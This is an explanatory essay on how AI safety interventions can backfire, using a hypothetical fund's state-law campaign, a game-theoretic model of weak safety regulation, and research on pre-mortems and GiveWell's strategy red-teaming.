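# Structured methods for anticipating backfire in AI safety strategy

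## How efforts to make AI safer can do harm, and what a method for foreseeing it must achieve

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The people who do it fund research, draft laws, run campaigns and test new models. Any deliberate action of this kind is an intervention. An intervention backfires when it leaves the risk it targets higher than if nobody had acted.

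An intervention backfires when its total effect is bad, whatever the size of that effect. This differs from ordinary failure, where a research programme produces nothing useful and wastes its money but leaves the risk unchanged. Almost anything one does about AI has some unwelcome side effect, and a side effect amounts to backfire only when it outweighs the benefit. Sign uncertainty is real doubt about whether an intervention's total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative).

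In a hypothetical example, a fund is deciding whether to spend $2 million on a public campaign for a state law that would require developers to run safety tests on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The setting is realistic, since US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The campaign fails if the legislature ignores it, and backfires if it leads developers to test less than they would have without it and nothing else makes up for the loss.

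### The main routes to harm

Safety research can speed up progress in AI capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it to get models to do what people want, and it then became a standard step in turning raw language models into commercial chatbots. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. Safety and capability may be linked in a given system, or someone may repurpose a safety advance to make a system fitter for deployment. Researchers still dispute whether human-feedback training has raised or lowered overall risk, because it also makes models less toxic and more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

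The writer Wei Dai raises a subtler version of the worry in *Quotes*, a forum compilation of recent remarks on backfire. Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a safety problem they can understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, which leaves less time for the problems they cannot see.

Safety work can also create false reassurance. Scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of properties such as truthfulness, tend to rise with a model's general capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that this allows "safetywashing", in which a developer relabels an ordinary gain in performance as progress on safety. The fund's testing law could have the same problem if every more capable model passes the tests it requires. The law would merely fail if nobody relied on the results, but it would backfire if legislators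 or companies dropped other precautions because of them.

Safety measures can also concentrate power, because officials who can hold back dangerous models can also decide who gets to use valuable ones. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security and cybersecurity, required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by 10 July the latest and most powerful models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had been widely released, but only after the government gave the go-ahead.

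In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says that having only a few AI companies makes it easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but leaves a very powerful technology in very few hands. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Somebody at the high end can reasonably accept some concentration of power in exchange for safety, while somebody at the low end will think the same policy creates more risk than it removes. More detail about the policy itself would not settle this disagreement.

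Campaigns can also polarise politics, so that a measure which might have drawn support from all sides becomes identified with one camp. By late June 2026, super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend without limit) had put more than $50 million of AI-related money into that year's elections. Fortune (2026), citing the publication Transformer, attributed $22 million to "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million to "pro-safety" ones. The invented fund's $2 million would be about 4% of the total. These figures show that there are two organised camps, but the damage would come from voters or legislators dividing along the same line, which the figures do not establish.

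A campaign can also provoke opponents who would otherwise not have acted. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored a law regulating AI and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include investors in OpenAI, spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him, and Fortune traced the spending to anger over his legislation. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher. Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), cautioned against concluding that money simply bought the result. The Information went further and called it a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, whose interest in Bores had turned a little-noticed race into national news and probably made voters think more about AI. Opponents' interventions can therefore backfire too, which makes the net effect of provoking them hard to judge.

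### How a weak standard can lower safety

Each of these cases shows harm along one path, but none shows that total risk went up. A formal model can at least show how a safety law could lower safety even when every firm obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents such a model with two firms. A generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as medicine or law.

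The regulator moves first, announcing a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The generalist then raises the technology's safety from zero to some level. The specialist either raises it further or gives up, in which case both firms earn nothing. If the specialist continues, the product goes to market and the two firms share the revenue.

The simplest version needs only a little algebra. Call the generalist's level *g* and the final level *s*. Revenue equals *s*, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

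- generalist's profit = *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist's profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without a law, the specialist gains most by adding 0.25, wherever the base camp is. The generalist, who can predict this, also does best by adding 0.25, so final safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The generalist can now add nothing, leaving the specialist to either quit for zero profit or reach 0.49 by itself, which costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245. The specialist chooses to reach 0.49, for a profit of about 0.005. The generalist collects its 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it made before, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law.

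| Safety floor | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 on the generalist, 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but other floors cause larger ones. With an equal split, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before, so the law changes nothing. At 0.5 or above, the law cannot lower safety, because the floor is at least as high as the level the firms would have reached on their own. "Weak" in the paper's title refers to a floor below that level.

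With well-chosen floors on both firms, safety doubles and both make more money. Without a law, they don't reach this outcome because the specialist moves last. If the generalist raised its investment to 0.5, trusting the specialist to do its part, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and the generalist would end up poorer than before. The law acts as a commitment device because each firm can invest knowing that the other has to follow.

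Laufer and colleagues proved that this result is not specific to the chosen numbers. In the one-dimensional game, whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. A later version of the paper extends the result to firms that invest in performance as well as safety, provided they would invest in both without regulation. A floor on the generalist alone never backfires.

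However, the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that safety is a single number, costs rise with the square of effort, customers pay for safety, and penalties are severe enough that nobody cheats. Its main results concern one generalist and one specialist. It also assumes that any safety the generalist builds in will remain, although the paper notes evidence that later adaptation of an AI model can erode it. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law.

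The backfire does not occur in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where one provider serves several competing firms and negotiates an access fee with each. In this model, a minimum standard on those firms never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict one can make them refuse the technology altogether. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and direct bargaining.

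The timing of the bargain probably matters a great deal. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which firms negotiated the revenue split, and found backfire under all three bargaining rules they tried. But their firms settled the split before either invested, so the generalist could cut back and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards. If it leaves more of the work to its customers, they have less to gain from the technology and pay a lower fee. Whether weak rules backfire in practice may therefore depend on how AI companies write their contracts, which neither paper examines. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are a large part of the case for testing frontier models.

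This is mostly good news for the invented fund. Its bill requires developers of frontier models, who are generalists, to test them, and that does not lower safety in either model. The danger would come from an amendment that moved the duty to companies that build applications, a compromise a campaign might accept to win. A weak law could still do harm through political effects, which neither model includes. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, considers whether modest rules make stronger ones easier to pass or create "regulation fatigue", where legislators feel they have already dealt with the problem. He finds the evidence for both effects unclear.

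### Why backfire is hard to notice

A business that makes things worse for its customers usually finds out because they leave, but safety projects get no such signal. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that have no positive impact while the people running them believe otherwise. The paper treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption is easy to see in users, citations and funding, but effectiveness is not. If effectiveness is negative, each new user or donor increases the harm while making the project look more successful.

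Feedback is also slow. The fund's campaign might take a year, and the law might take another year to come into force. The catastrophe the law is meant to make less likely might be a decade away, or might never happen, whatever the policy. Neither a decade without a catastrophe nor a catastrophe itself would show whether the law had reduced the risk.

The fund also has no comparison case. To know that the campaign raised the risk, it would need to see the same state in the same years without the campaign. Neighbouring states are a poor substitute because frontier developers sell the same models in all of them, and a law in one state can change what happens in the others.

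Regulated firms adapt too. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists some of the ways they do this, including minimising their formal exposure, moving functions to another organisation or jurisdiction, and pushing risk onto downstream users. The regulator's figures then improve while the harm reappears somewhere the figures do not cover. Under these conditions, even experienced people are unsure whether their work has helped. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, rates his own odds of doing good rather than harm as barely better than even.

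### Five methods, and what would count as success

If backfire is this hard to see afterwards, there is a strong case for looking for it beforehand. The fund can use five structured methods. In a pre-mortem, the team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A strategy red team is a group assigned to find faults in the plan or its reasoning, though the term "red team" often refers to people who test an AI model by attacking it. Seeking out dissenters means finding people who actually hold the opposing view and hearing them before the decision. The fund can also estimate the probability that the campaign does net harm, which turns a vague worry into a number, though *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can determine whether the net effect is good or bad without making an arbitrary judgment. Finally, staged commitment splits the plan into steps that each need a fresh decision,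 with exit conditions, which are events or dates, fixed in advance, at which the fund stops or reverses course.

It is easy to run any of these and come away with a longer list of concerns. That alone is a weak recommendation, because a long list can also talk a fund out of a good grant. Evidence for a method can reach four levels, each harder to show than the one before:

1. It surfaces more problems. The fund's staff write down twenty ways the campaign could go wrong instead of eight.
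2. It improves judgements of likelihood. The staff become better at telling which of the twenty are probable, and across many such forecasts, the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.
3. It changes decisions. The fund rewrites the bill, delays the campaign or gives the money to something else.
4. It improves outcomes. Risk from AI ends up lower than it would have been if the fund had skipped the exercise.

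Researchers can test in an afternoon whether a method helps people find more problems, by asking two groups to criticise the same plan, one with the method and one without, and counting the problems each finds. Testing whether it helps people judge likelihoods takes longer, because researchers have to wait to see whether the forecasts were right. They can easily record whether the method changed a decision, but the new decision may be worse. To show that the method improves outcomes, they would have to compare many organisations that used it with similar ones that did not, and would need a measure of the risk itself, which AI safety does not yet have.

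## Pre-mortems: assuming the plan has failed and asking why

A pre-mortem needs only a plan, the people who know it and some paper. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised the method and brought it to a wide audience with a two-page article in *Harvard Business Review*. Doctors hold a post-mortem to learn why a patient died. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, puts the inquiry at the start of a project, while the team can still change the plan. A session runs as follows:

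1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the leader has recorded them all.
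5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Others have added steps to Klein's pre-mortem. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company where the project leader read out his own reason for the failure first, to show that candour was safe, and then held a second session on remedies. In their work on national security strategy for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have participants judge which failures are at all likely. Klein's original has no such step, so it produces a list of reasons without probabilities.

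One of Klein's examples concerns software for planning military air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a team member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein chose this case to promote his own method, so it is weak evidence that pre-mortems usually work, but it shows the kind of problem he had in mind, where people on a team already have both the concern and the solution but haven't mentioned either.

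### Certainty and permission

One explanation for why a pre-mortem might work better than asking for comments is that it treats failure as certain. If failure is only a possibility, a team can spend the meeting arguing about whether it will happen. Once the leader declares that the plan has failed, only the cause is left to discuss.

A pre-mortem also gives people permission to raise doubts. Doubting a plan that colleagues are excited about can look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked for doubts, and the person with the sharpest one looks clever. McDermott (2023) describes a class in which Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd but assumed Klein had his reasons.

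Treating failure as certain should help a person working alone, while permission to voice doubts should matter only in a group whose members have something to lose by speaking. Most of the experiments used students judging someone else's plan, with nobody present who could promote or fire them. They therefore provide some evidence about the effect of certainty but very little about the effect of permission, which may well be more valuable in a real organisation.

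### The "30%" claim

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it. This figure is widely repeated. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for software developers, repeats it and keeps the word "correctly".

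But as Collins notes in *The premortem*, Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether those reasons were correct or how good they were, so the extra ones may not have been useful.

Treating the failure as certain seems to matter more than imagining a future date, although Klein's term for the technique, "prospective hindsight", suggests that it works by having people look back from the future. The 30% difference was between a certain event and a possible one, and Mitchell and colleagues attributed it to certainty. A leader who asks "what might have gone wrong by 2028?" sets a future date but leaves the failure uncertain. CUNY's *Perform a Project "Premortem" to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, a textbook chapter,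 mistakenly credits the 30% gain to imagining what *could* go wrong, which is roughly what the comparison group did.

### Does it find better problems?

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) tested quality directly. Gallop recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and assigned 51 to the pre-mortem and 50 to ordinary brainstorming, in teams of four to six. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

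A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams produced significantly more high-quality risks and better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether the teams had caught "black swans", the improbable and very damaging problems that the original planners had missed, and the pre-mortem teams caught more of them.

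Of the studies in the literature, this one comes closest to checking the methods against known answers, and its result is encouraging. But it covers a single case, and 101 people in teams of that size make only about twenty teams, or ten per method. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reports a similar result from another profession. In an experiment with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, the pre-mortem beat brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the fraud risks identified.

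Comparing pre-mortems with brainstorming is a weak test, because brainstormers aren't told to consider failure. Researchers at Michigan Technological University ran a stronger test by comparing pre-mortems with asking people to think through the worst case. When 72 participants judged their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of solutions and reasons for failure, though of different kinds. When 82 participants judged a complex, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. So some of the benefit probably comes from thinking about failure at all, and how much the pre-mortem adds beyond that depends on the task.

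### Does it change confidence, decisions or results?

In the best-known experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured how confident 178 university students were in a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 swine flu. They assigned the students to one of five conditions: a pre-mortem, listing pros and cons, listing only cons, a general critique, or a control. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. The plan was never used in a real outbreak, so nobody could tell whether the drop in confidence or the recovery was justified.

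Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem* (2020), ran a smaller version with 53 students. The plan was their university's response to a possible security breach, which gave everybody five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure became significantly less confident in the plan than those who did the unrelated task, and the effect was large (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment, 43 students did the pre-mortem either alone or in groups, and their confidence fell by about the same amount either way. Permission to voice doubts in front of others therefore cannot explain much of the fall, although students discussing a password policy had little reason to hold back anyway.

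Lower confidence is useful only if people act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people), predicted fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some did a pre-mortem on their own performance. Others, depending on the study, imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that might be good or bad, or did no such exercise.

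The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But those who did it were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to take corrective action, such as doing research or revising a prediction. These were individuals working on personal goals, and a project team with a manager in charge of the list might behave differently. Still, the finding about blame should worry the invented fund, whose staff could fill a page with plausible causes, such as "the industry outspent us" and "Washington overrode the states", that give them no reason to change the plan.

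Teams with a real project also sometimes fail to act on the problems and solutions they identify. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in total, through a year-long project to build a video game. Teams named an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common reason was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams scaled back their design. Every team did a pre-mortem, so the study cannot show what difference the exercise made.

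The method's supporters mostly expect small adjustments. In a remark reposted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan nearing adoption would lead people to tweak it but not usually to abandon it. Koller and Lovallo go further and say that pre-mortems come after the decision to proceed and are not meant to change it. They see this as an advantage because people speak more freely when they aren't threatening the project.

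Only one experiment measured how well plans worked when people carried them out. *Premortem light* (2016) tested a shortened version on 48 student cadets at Michigan Tech, who tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used the pre-mortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer to complete the course. A later write-up, which counts 52 cadets, reports the same pattern. The cadets could see within minutes whether a plan had worked, but a fund trying to reduce risk from AI may never find out.

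### Explaining a failure makes it seem likelier

Most of the praise for pre-mortems rests on the finding that they lower people's confidence. *Bias Busters*, for instance, says they reduce "overconfidence", but the experiments measured confidence. Confidence is overconfidence only if it is too high, and there is a well-established reason why it would fall even if it had been exactly right to begin with.

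When people explain how something could happen, they come to think it more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) demonstrated this with 307 psychology students, who read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. Finally, all the students gave their own view of the relationship, from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning none.

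| What the students explained | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 |
| Why there is no relationship | 8.10 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.12 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

The students knew that the relationship they were explaining was hypothetical, but explaining it still shifted their judgments by about two points in the direction they had argued. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of reasons for it, and they have just thought of some. Hirt and Markman review earlier research that found the same effect in predictions about elections, sport and participants' own performance.

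A team doing a pre-mortem is like the students who explained a single relationship, and its members would probably lose confidence in an excellent plan as well as a poor one. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes the method as drawing on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after learning that it happened, and suggests that this may lead to a more accurate view of the risk. It could if teams start out overconfident by about as much as the exercise lowers their confidence. Planners often are too optimistic, which is the best argument for using the method as a blunt correction. But lowering confidence in every plan by the same amount does not help a team tell good plans from bad ones.

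Suppose the fund's staff put the chance that the bill passes at 80% before a pre-mortem and at 60% afterwards. The new estimate is more accurate only if the real chance is below 70%, and staff need information from outside the exercise to judge whether it is. US states enacted roughly one in eight of the AI bills introduced in 2025, so even 60% looks high unless this bill has unusual support. Nobody has a comparable base rate for how often safety laws backfire, so a fund that changes that estimate because of a vivid story has much less evidence to correct it with.

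Asking for more reasons is not a reliable fix. Some psychologists have proposed that people treat difficulty in thinking of reasons as evidence, so someone who struggles to find a twelfth way the plan could fail concludes that failure is unlikely. If so, a leader could raise or lower the estimated chance of failure just by changing how many reasons they ask for.

A second explanation works better. In the firefighter experiment, students who explained two different relationships ended up close to the control group, even when the second was not the opposite of the first. A fund could copy this by following its pre-mortem with a session that assumes the campaign succeeded. However, the experiment had no right answer, so it showed only that a second explanation returns people to roughly what they would have thought anyway. If the staff were overconfident to start with, the second session might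 make them so again.

Considering more scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Each possibility seemed more likely as they elaborated it, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Flexible thinkers were more susceptible to this error than their more dogmatic colleagues, though they otherwise forecast better.

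These results seem to conflict because the two groups answered in different ways. Hirt and Markman's students had to place one mark on one scale, so reasons to move it up offset reasons to move it down. Tetlock's experts rated each future separately, so every rating could rise. The students' method would be safer for the fund, whose staff could divide 100% between a few outcomes, such as the bill failing with no further effect, the law helping, the law making no difference, and the campaign doing net harm. If they instead write six stories of how the campaign might do harm and give each a 20% chance, they imply a 74% chance that at least one comes true (assuming the six are independent), which few of them would accept if asked directly.

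### Asking about backfire

To find ways the campaign might backfire, the leader has to tell staff that the bill passed and that the risk from AI is higher than if the fund had done nothing, then ask them why. Staff who hear only that the campaign failed will assume that the bill did not pass, and they will explain that instead. With the first premise, the invented fund might get lists like these.

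| | "The campaign failed" | "The campaign won and the world is worse" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amendments | The sponsors refused to soften the bill and lost the swing votes | The sponsors softened the bill by moving the testing duty from model developers to companies that build applications |
| Tests | Legislators found the tests too technical to defend | Every new model passed the tests, and companies dropped stricter checks of their own |
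| Opponents | An industry group outspent the campaign | The industry group lost, then raised far more money to defeat AI laws in other states |
| Parties | The campaign found sponsors in only one party | The bill passed on a party-line vote, and the other party now opposes any AI safety law |
| Officials | The governor vetoed the bill because of its cost | The testing agency gained a say over who may release powerful models, and favoured firms with good connections |
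| Timing | The legislative session ended before the final vote | Legislators felt they had dealt with AI and shelved a stronger bill |

The lists lead to different plans. More money, more sponsors, a simpler bill or an earlier start could address most of the failures on the left, while those on the right require either a different project or limits on what the fund will accept.

The first row is the most awkward because the two lists lead to opposite advice. A fund that ran only the ordinary pre-mortem would learn that stubbornness might sink the bill, and would enter the negotiations more willing to compromise. But the compromise on offer could be the one that, in Laufer and colleagues' model, can leave safety lower than having no law. An ordinary pre-mortem can therefore make backfire more likely by making a team more willing to accept harmful terms.

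The wording has to include "than if the fund had done nothing" because AI might become more dangerous over the next few years whatever one state does, and staff could explain a worse world without mentioning their campaign. Gandhi and colleagues found a tendency to blame outside causes, which makes this more likely. The leader can guard against it by requiring staff to name something the campaign did in every answer and trace the steps from there to the higher risk. For example, staff would have to expand "Developers cut corners" into "Our law set a minimum, and developers who had been doing more cut back to it."

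The fund should also run a round in which the campaign lost and left things worse. The campaign might have provoked well-funded opposition without achieving anything, or taught legislators that AI safety is a losing issue. A fund that examines only the harm its grants might do will tend to make no grants, so it also needs to consider the risks of doing nothing. Klein now teaches a "double-barreled" pre-mortem, listed in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, that weighs the risk of acting against the risk of inaction.

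None of the experiments described above used the backfire question. They give some reason to expect that it would produce more and better entries than an open request for concerns, since assuming that harm is certain should help in the same way as assuming that failure is certain. People may be less willing to answer it, even when the leader invites them to, because telling colleagues that their life's work might make a catastrophe more likely is harder than saying that a campaign might lose. An invitation also can't bring out an objection that nobody in the room holds, which is a reason to include people who really disagree.

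The session also has to come earlier than Koller and Lovallo recommend. Their timing suits a choice between a good version of a project and a better one. Under sign uncertainty, the fund is deciding whether to go ahead at all, and some of the harms on the right of the table, such as a party-line split, would be very hard to repair once the campaign had begun. The fund should hold the session while it can still spend the $2 million on something else, and accept that people may speak less freely when the grant is at stake. Some entries can then become stopping rules, such as withdrawing support if the testing duty moves to application builders.

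Such a list does not show which entries would decide the matter, and having a language model write it is unlikely to help. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether models could name in advance the factual questions their own forecasts would depend on, by comparing those questions with the points on which many model forecasts of the same event disagreed. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 world events, the questions matched the points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have. One of the eleven prompts for the world events was a pre-mortem, and for the basketball games the models had even read every report the forecasts drew on. The study tested models and not people, but a fund should not treat a chatbot's fluent list as a guide to what matters most.

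A written list can also be dangerous. Miller and Rosenblum warn that in government the results of a pre-mortem, or just the news that one took place, may leak and undermine support for the strategy. They ran theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. The problem is worse for a political campaign, because opponents could use a memo headed "how our law could make AI more dangerous" against it. But without a record, nobody can check a year later whether any of the predicted failures are happening. Miller and Rosenblum also warn that participants may use the exercise to water a plan down or delay it in the hope of removing all risk.

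## Red-teaming a strategy: assigning people to find its faults

A pre-mortem relies on the people who made the plan, so it can reveal only doubts that at least one of them already has. Strategy red-teaming gives the plan to other people. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" force plays the enemy.

People who red-team an AI model try to make it do something it should refuse to do, such as explain how to build a weapon, and they can often see at once whether they have succeeded. Critics of a strategy can only argue that it rests on a false assumption or will have unintended effects, and somebody then has to decide whether they are right. The invented fund could easily confuse the two exercises, because its bill might require developers to red-team their models. A strategy red team would ask whether passing such a bill would reduce the risk from AI.

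### What the exercise involves

Organisations run strategy red teams in different ways, but a thorough exercise has six parts:

1. The person who will make the decision sets the question and says which decision depends on the answer.
2. That person picks critics who did not write the plan and whose careers do not depend on whoever did.
3. The critics get the full reasoning, including the estimates, the sources and the options the authors rejected.
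4. They rank the faults they find by how much each one would change the decision.
5. The plan's authors answer the most serious faults in writing. They can change the plan, explain why they disagree, or say what they will find out and by when.
6. On a date fixed in advance, somebody checks what became of each fault.

It is hard to find critics who are both independent and knowledgeable. Anyone who knows AI policy well enough to find faults in the fund's campaign has probably worked with the people running it, while a complete outsider will first have to learn basics such as what a frontier model is. Ranking the critics' objections, requiring a response to them and checking on them later connects the list to a decision.

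### GiveWell's red team

The fullest public record of such an exercise comes from GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and recommends them to donors. Donors have given more than $1 billion on its recommendation to four health programmes: insecticide-treated bed nets, preventive malaria medicine for young children, vitamin A supplements, and small cash payments to Nigerian families who have their babies vaccinated.

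GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes an exercise in which about five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each programme between August and November 2023, roughly 40 working weeks in total. Most of the five had little experience with the programmes. Another five to seven colleagues, who knew the research better, answered their questions and assessed their arguments. One to four outside experts per programme sent written comments. The team asked how GiveWell might be overestimating or underestimating each programme, and whether it would approach the work differently if it were starting that day.

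The red team identified 14 problems. GiveWell classed four as mistakes it should already have dealt with. It had not properly counted people who would get nets or vaccines without its help, had trusted data on deaths too readily, had neglected overlaps between programmes, and had talked too little to outside experts. GiveWell already knew about the other ten but had put them off, so for those the red team mainly gave it a reason to address them.

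GiveWell also forecast that, out of about $325 million in grants that year, the exercise would add $5 million to $40 million and prevent $5 million to $40 million. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, which GiveWell published in December 2025, reports that the exercise added about $37 million in grants and prevented about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million.

Most of this came from correcting a single mistake, which was relying on one source for how many people a disease kills. When GiveWell added United Nations estimates for Chad, its figure for malaria deaths there rose by about 70%, and it directed over $29 million in new funding to nets and medicine there. GiveWell also found that it had overestimated malaria in the Nigerian state of Anambra, and did not renew a $20 million net campaign there.

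Finding a real fault can also leave every decision unchanged. GiveWell had assumed that 5% to 10% of people would have bed nets without its campaigns. It now thinks that 25% to 30% of young children would sleep under one anyway, which makes the campaigns 20% to 25% less cost-effective. No grant changed as a result, presumably because the campaigns still looked better than the alternatives.

By GiveWell's own account, the exercise changed its decisions, and it added more grants than it stopped. The dollar figures are uncertain because GiveWell had no comparison group and had to guess how much credit the red team deserved for each change. For example, if it turned down a $10 million grant and gave the red team 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million. GiveWell acknowledges that some of the changes might have happened anyway. Both totals fell within the forecast ranges, but those ranges were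 wide, and GiveWell published them in September 2024, when most of the year they covered had already passed.

It is harder to say whether the new decisions were better. If the United Nations figures for Chad are less accurate than the ones they supplemented, the red team moved money to the wrong place. The team also missed a possible problem. After it had finished, critics told GiveWell they thought the main analysis behind its vitamin A estimates showed substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out disappointing ones.

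Later checks of the grants themselves could help. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff admitted that they had not always done such checks as well as they would have liked, and described several recent ones. One published check found that a vitamin A programme in Nigeria was three to eleven times as cost-effective as handing out cash, depending on the state, compared with an original estimate of 24 times. A similar check in Chad could establish how many nets arrived and what they cost, but any estimate of the deaths they prevented would still depend on the disputed data.

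### Faults of size and faults of sign

Nearly all the problems GiveWell found concerned how much good a programme does. Very few raised the possibility that it does harm.

The clearest exception involves a newer type of bed net containing piperonyl butoxide (PBO), a chemical that stops mosquitoes from breaking down the insecticide. While following up the red team's point about overlapping programmes, GiveWell found evidence that these nets might increase malaria in areas where people use certain indoor sprays. The likely reason is that PBO blocks the mosquito enzymes that convert one such spray, pirimiphos-methyl, into its poisonous form.

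The study GiveWell quotes appears to have counted dead mosquitoes, not malaria cases, so the evidence is less direct than GiveWell's wording suggests. With the spray alone, 77% to 78% of the mosquitoes died, compared with 55% to 59% when the household also had nets. A net also keeps mosquitoes off the person under it, so the combination may still protect people better than the spray alone. Even so, a fund worried about backfire would want to find this kind of fault. Each measure works on its own, and a researcher who looked only at nets would have had no reason to notice the clash.

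Another finding came closer to showing harm. GiveWell now estimates that when the cash payments for vaccination stop, vaccination rates end up slightly lower than if the payments had never started. This reduces the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness in new states by 10% to 30% but leaves it well above zero, so it does not amount to backfire.

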